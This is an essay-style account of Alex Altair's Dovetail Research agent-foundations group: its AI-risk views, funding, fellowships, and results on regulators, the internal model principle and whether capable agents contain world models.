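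Altair expected even small results to take years. Using a PhD as his guide, he thought he should have something that could be written up as a paper by the end of his third year (2024, counting from 2022), and he hoped for a substantial body of results, perhaps negative ones, by the end of his sixth (2027). The agent structure post came out in the third year. It could count as the start of a paper, though it poses a problem without solving it.

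### Dovetail's bets and Altair's views on AI risk

The agenda is mostly a list of questions, with short notes on how the answers might help. Dovetail's wiki covers this in more detail. Altair wrote the wiki alone, at least at first, and he warns in *About this wiki* that its statements about agents are opinions most researchers in the field wouldn't accept unchanged.

The wiki describes two main bets. One is that many of the arguments for existential risk from AI can become theorems. Dovetail hopes such proofs would make it easier for developers to coordinate and give regulation more legitimacy. The other bet is on finding safe architectures. Dovetail thinks that a system's safety depends largely on general features of its design, such as how strong an optimizer it is, whether it optimizes only within a limited domain, and how close it comes to an ideal agent. It also expects to find these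 features more efficiently through mathematics than through experiments on existing models.

This research matters only if people can apply its results to the AI they actually build, which is probably the hardest part. Altair's own measure is easy to calculate for coins, but he concedes that calculating it for realistic systems takes a great deal of computation. According to Dovetail's *Defining agents*, success could be a formal test that finds an agent inside an AI system and locates the agent's world model and values. Researchers might then be able to give the agent a different goal.

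Altair is "severely concerned" about existential risk from AI, but he doesn't consider it anywhere near 99.9% likely. He sees proofs as a way to understand how systems behave, and isn't trying to build AI that comes with a proof of safety. He thinks one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on agent foundations, but he makes an exception for himself because theory is what he is comparatively good at. He doesn't trust other people to take care of policy. He wrote that nobody in AI safety has anything under control, and that he was crossing his fingers about the rest.

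Altair doesn't see a good future coming from a single AI that works out human values and then maximizes them for everyone. He sees the best chance in using less powerful AI to upload or upgrade human minds, so that people themselves become the superintelligence. He doubted there would be enough time for this.

Altair is no less worried in his later statements. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), he calls powerful agents "fatally dangerous by default". He is also "pretty sure" that precise concepts exist for safer kinds of system, including agents that let people correct them and powerful optimizers that don't rapidly improve themselves. The essay doesn't mention upgrading human minds.

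Altair wanted his work to appear in the overview as Dovetail research. The overview also listed problems the work might help with, including that humans couldn't take part as equals if superintelligent systems made a deal over their values. Altair said he wouldn't have included that problem, and that he mostly hoped to help people understand such problems rather than solve them.

### Feedback and experiments

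A commenter on the 2023 agenda asked Altair what his feedback loops were. The commenter had a sense that agent foundations was important but worried that nobody would know if they were making real progress, and wondered if researchers could find out sooner than "a few years".

Another commenter replied that pressure for quick feedback could ruin this kind of work, because people who start a new field often sense that something is wrong long before they can explain it, and others can't easily judge a hunch. Einstein was puzzling over light at 16 and had nothing to publish on it for about ten years. If researchers have to show progress quickly, they may study whatever is easiest to measure. The first commenter accepted the risk but thought that people could learn good research taste through deliberate effort, and that time was too short to pass up the attempt. The first commenter also thought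 Altair was probably already doing what made sense.

When someone asked why he didn't study current neural networks, Altair said he didn't necessarily expect future AI to work in a whole new way. He thought the danger must come from something more general about intelligence and agency, because people had first argued that AI could be an existential risk before neural networks were obviously useful for anything. He wanted to find the mathematics behind those arguments before designing safe versions of existing systems. He agreed that this was "a really long feedback loop", and said he regularly checked that his ideas could still apply to machine learning in principle.

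A more pessimistic commenter in the same thread thought that interest in optimization had peaked around 2019 or 2020 because researchers had found little use for it. In the commenter's view, sharp categories work only for very simple systems, and every AI worth worrying about would end up in the same top category. The commenter also doubted that outside theorists could change the minds of leading scientists at the big laboratories, who already have their favourite theories.

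By August 2025 Altair had become firmer in his doubts about experiments, writing that he found it hard even to think how they would be relevant. He argued that powerful agents didn't exist yet, that it would be reckless to build one in order to study it, and that existing models didn't show the behaviour he was trying to understand. He thought researchers already had enough information about agents and lacked only understanding. He modelled his approach on the theory of computation, and seriously doubted that Turing had needed experiments for his 1936 paper.

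The longest reply, by someone who has since deleted their account, called this a selection effect, arguing that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. Computation, the critic added, may simply be an unusually tidy subject. The critic also said that there are already agents to study, since humans are fairly good examples and AI models are cheap to test. A theory that explains nothing about either might explain nothing about more powerful AI. Another commenter defended Altair with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that the ideas on the list lasted because scientists later tested them.

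The critic is right that Altair's checks (explaining an idea, trying it on examples and proving things about it) are good at catching confusion but much worse at catching a clear theory of the wrong thing. Turing's example supports Altair once a definition is in place, but somebody still has to find out how well the definition fits real systems, and observation can help with that. Altair's claim about existing models also gets weaker as those models act more like agents.

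Dovetail accepts that its problems have no well-defined test of success, and aims for definitions that people generally agree on. Altair and another LessWrong writer, Elizabeth, discussed whether a field that is more like mathematics than science can have a paradigm at all, and planned to look at how chaos theory got one. General agreement is a weak test while so few people work on the subject. The Game of Life calculation from Altair's 2023 draft would be a small but more independent test, because it could show whether his measure finds an optimizer that everyone can already see.

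## How Dovetail Research works

Altair began paying other people to do research in 2024, at first with his own money. He then received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds work on risks to humanity's future. The terms allowed him to keep all of it as salary, but he planned to spend it on other researchers. That September he advertised for a researcher in *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024).

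### The first fellowship

Altair offered fellows $25 an hour, about what he thought a graduate student earned, for 20 hours a week over three months. He kept the hours short partly to make the grant last and partly because he thinks that after about 20 hours a week on a big abstract problem, people get less out of each extra hour. He said his own mathematics was at the level of a second-year graduate student, and that a sufficiently experienced fellow might end up advising him.

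Applicants had a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview to come up with possible projects. Altair then paid them $200 to spend four to eight hours writing a proposal, and discussed it with them for another hour. This was a sensible test, since much of the work is turning a vague idea into a mathematical problem.

According to Altair's *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), 14 people applied. He interviewed four and accepted three. He turned some down because they weren't really interested in agent foundations or didn't know enough mathematics, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. Harwood, who had kept working with him part-time since AI Safety Camp, joined automatically.

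Harwood, who wrote his physics PhD at University College London on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, now worked on theorems about regulators, systems that keep something steady. Dovetail describes the other three as students. José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo, worked on the agent structure problem. Dalcy Ku, an undergraduate at Harvard, studied selection theorems, which aim to show that any agent passing some test must have some property, such as a world model. Daniel C, a master's student at Imperial College London, worked on ontology identification, roughly the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI system to the ones people use. All four spoke about their research at an online event, which Altair announced in *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*.

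Altair let the fellows choose their own projects. He later regretted this somewhat, because he couldn't follow four technical projects at once and the fellows had less reason to work together. They still met every week and organised their own sessions for reading papers and textbooks.

By mid-February 2025 he had paid the fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours. He had spent another $3,840 on a website ($2,600), a logo and illustrations ($800), copy-editing ($240) and the talks ($200). The fellows had worked less than he had budgeted for, so about $32,000 remained, and he used the savings to extend the fellowship by several months. He also looked into hiring someone to write two existing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, but decided it would cost far more than it was worth.

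The website introduced the name Dovetail, but Altair doesn't explain why he chose it. He wanted an agenda to define the group because he had more problems in mind than he could work on himself, though he still meant to decide which ones to fund.

### The internal model principle

Altair encourages fellows to write explainers, partly because he thinks most research is badly explained. Two of the group's explainers cover the internal model principle, a result from control theory. Dovetail's *Our Writings* gives the usual statement, that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, and says that "every word needs a footnote".

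If a room cools by 2 degrees an hour and its heater adds 4 degrees an hour for every degree the room is below the target, the room settles half a degree too cold. It can't stay at the target temperature because the heater would switch off there. A more sensitive heater would make the error smaller but never remove it.

The heater could also keep a number in memory that rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, and add that number to the heating rate. The room could then settle only at exactly the target temperature, where the number stops changing. At that point the number must be 2, the rate at which the room loses heat, so the heater contains a record of what it has to counteract. If the heat loss rose and fell every day, one fixed number wouldn't be enough, and the heater would need something inside it that followed the same cycle.

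In 1976, the control theorist W. M. Wonham published an abstract version that applies to much more than heaters. It assumes that the regulator keeps everything exactly on target. The regulator then has no error to react to, so its next internal state depends only on its current one. The theorem also assumes that any two different states of the environment would eventually lead to a difference inside the regulator.

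Suppose two environment states corresponded to the same internal state. The regulator would then go through the same sequence of internal states in both cases, and the difference between them would never appear. This contradicts the second assumption, so each environment state must have its own internal state, and the two must change in step, which is the sense in which the regulator contains a model.

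Dovetail's simplified version gives up some generality so that readers can see what the assumptions do. The second assumption is a strong one, because it already ties the inside of the regulator to the environment. Altair's advertisement suggested projects to remove two other limits. Wonham's theorem covers controllers that regulate their own internal state instead of the outside world, and it requires perfect regulation, which real controllers only approximate. Within its scope the principle is precise and well established, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) calls it a standard backbone of robust control. But the heater's model is a single number, much simpler than the world model of an agent that plans.

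Harwood worked on a related claim, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby from 1970. They argued that a regulator can do its job well only if it is a model of what it regulates, though people still dispute whether they proved it. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to make some output as predictable as possible.

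Other researchers have found a more modest reading of the slogan. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but not that the observer must. The agent structure problem is about what is really inside the system, so solving it requires a stronger result.

### No papers in the first round

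By early 2025 the fellows had written four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair said this was because they didn't have any results yet, so he evidently didn't think the two small ones counted for much. He was as hard on himself, writing, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

He thought the main reason was time. Bringing people up to speed took about three months, the whole length of the original fellowship. Similar programmes do produce papers, but he thought those projects were mostly experimental, so people could train a small model and write up whatever happened. Others had a leader with an established lab who could hand out pieces of a larger project.

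He also blamed his own skill. He could think of researchers who had got the kind of results he wanted in three months, and he wondered if he had been wrong to have fellows spend so much time on explainers. He said he was aiming for results, not papers, and that papers written without good results would mostly waste people's time. But he thought the LessWrong community was mostly mistaken to publish so little in academic venues, and he was open to the argument that trying harder to publish would lead to more results, not just more papers.

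Altair remained unsure how good he was at research or at running a group. Getting grants and willing fellows encouraged him, but he had seen other people repeatedly attract both without, in his opinion, making good use of them. His study of graduate mathematics was going well, and he could contribute to technical conversations. After the fellowship, he leaned slightly more towards leading other researchers instead of doing research himself.

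### ARIA's grant and the later cohorts

In 2025 Dovetail received a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists the project under Harwood's name as one of 15 "opportunity seeds", projects outside the agency's main programmes with budgets of up to £500,000. The list doesn't give individual amounts, but ARIA said in its *'Mathematics for Safe AI' funding call* that most would be below the maximum.

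Harwood now led the group with Altair, and they planned to add four to six people. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) offered ten weeks' work at £36,000 a year, full-time or half-time, with a chance of staying for a year. At that rate, four to six people working full-time for a year would cost £144,000 to £216,000, excluding any pay for the two leaders. The application process was almost the same as before, with £200 for the proposal.

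The ten-week fellowship is shorter than the three months Altair had said people needed just to get started. The 2025 advertisement reduces that estimate to about six weeks, but says results usually take longer than ten weeks. The short fellowship therefore works mainly as a trial, and people who stay for a year are much more likely to finish something.

The winter cohort started around November 2025 and gave talks in early 2026. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists talks by Santiago Cifuentes and Margot Stakenborg on world models, Léo Cymbalista on computational mechanics, Winter Cross on the structure of policies, and Guillermo Martin on whether a reward signal can represent every goal.

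Dovetail recruited again in spring 2026, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice in its bulletin. In 2025, Dovetail had preferred applicants based in the UK, but according to the listing *Research Fellowship (2026)*, applicants now had to live there and be able to start by 1 June, for the same pay as before.

### Do capable agents need world models?

The later cohorts had a strong theorem to build on. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can watch its choices can reconstruct its environment.

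Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability p, and you want to learn p from an agent without touching the lever. You offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can step left first and then get the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or step right first and then get it to open more than k times. A capable agent picks whichever is likelier, and you can see which from its first step. As you raise k, the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at around k = 30, p is about 0.3. You can repeat this for every action in every state until you have a map of the whole environment.

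The precise version covers agents that achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, for goals of up to n steps. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, goals of 101 steps give p to within about 0.07, and goals of 10,001 steps to within about 0.007.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any truly general AI must learn a world model. This depends on which goals count as general. An agent that does well on every version of the lever question almost has to know p, because the question is more or less a test of p. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement therefore invited applicants to find a more plausible set of goals that would give the same result.

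In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) reduced the number of goals the agent has to be good at. The agent chooses only between a run of successes and a run of failures. If p, the chance of success, is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.24). An ideal agent's choices therefore show that p lies between about 0.28 and 0.32, and longer runs narrow this range. For large n, the error also shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

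The original theorem also assumed that the agent never acts at random. Cifuentes shows that an agent that makes random choices must still learn about its environment if δ is below ½. At ½, it could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin every time and reveal nothing.

The last extension covers agents that can't see everything. Suppose all states look the same to the agent. If it wanders at random with no deadline, it will still pull the lever as often as it needs to, so the only decision that matters is the first step. The theorem therefore implies that even an agent that can never tell where it is must have a model of its world. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need the model. The result might also fail if the agent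 were penalized for slowness.

This paper came out about three months after Cifuentes joined, much faster than Altair had come to expect. It helped that Cifuentes started from a finished theorem whose assumptions were already written down. That gives some support to the argument about papers that Altair had conceded a year earlier. The paper has had at least a little notice outside the field. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which is about training language models to simulate environments, cites it.

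Altair's first paper with a new theorem also appeared in February 2026, a year after he wrote that he had never produced a result. Harwood and Faustino share the main credit for it. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much an agent's behaviour reveals about the world when the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

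Their world has n states, and the agent can take m actions in each. A policy picks one action per state, so there are m^n policies. If you know nothing about the environment, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, because swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/m^n of the possible worlds, which gives you exactly n log2(m) bits of information about the environment. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for all the usual ways of adding up rewards over time.

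These 200 bits are a small part of a full description, which would need 39,600 separate probabilities. The theorem also applies only to perfect agents that see their whole environment, and Harwood and colleagues don't claim anything about how the agent stores the information. The exact figure assumes that no action is favored in advance. It is the most information that learning the best of m^n policies could provide. If a few policies were usually best, learning the best one would provide less.

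Besides the group's work on world models, Harwood and Jeremy Gillen started a Dovetail project on "natural latents", which are roughly summaries of what several parts of the world have in common. They planned to compete for a bounty for proving that a summary with some randomness can always be replaced by one without randomness that is almost as good. Just before they started, John Wentworth and David Lorell published a proof and closed the bounty. Harwood later reported that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the claim, so the published proof evidently didn't settle it.

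In 2026 a fellow returned to the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which links a controller's success at reducing disorder to its information about the environment. Altair had suggested in his first advertisement that the theorem could be extended to goals other than reducing disorder. The fellow worked on a version for goal-directed systems, with significant help on the proofs from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
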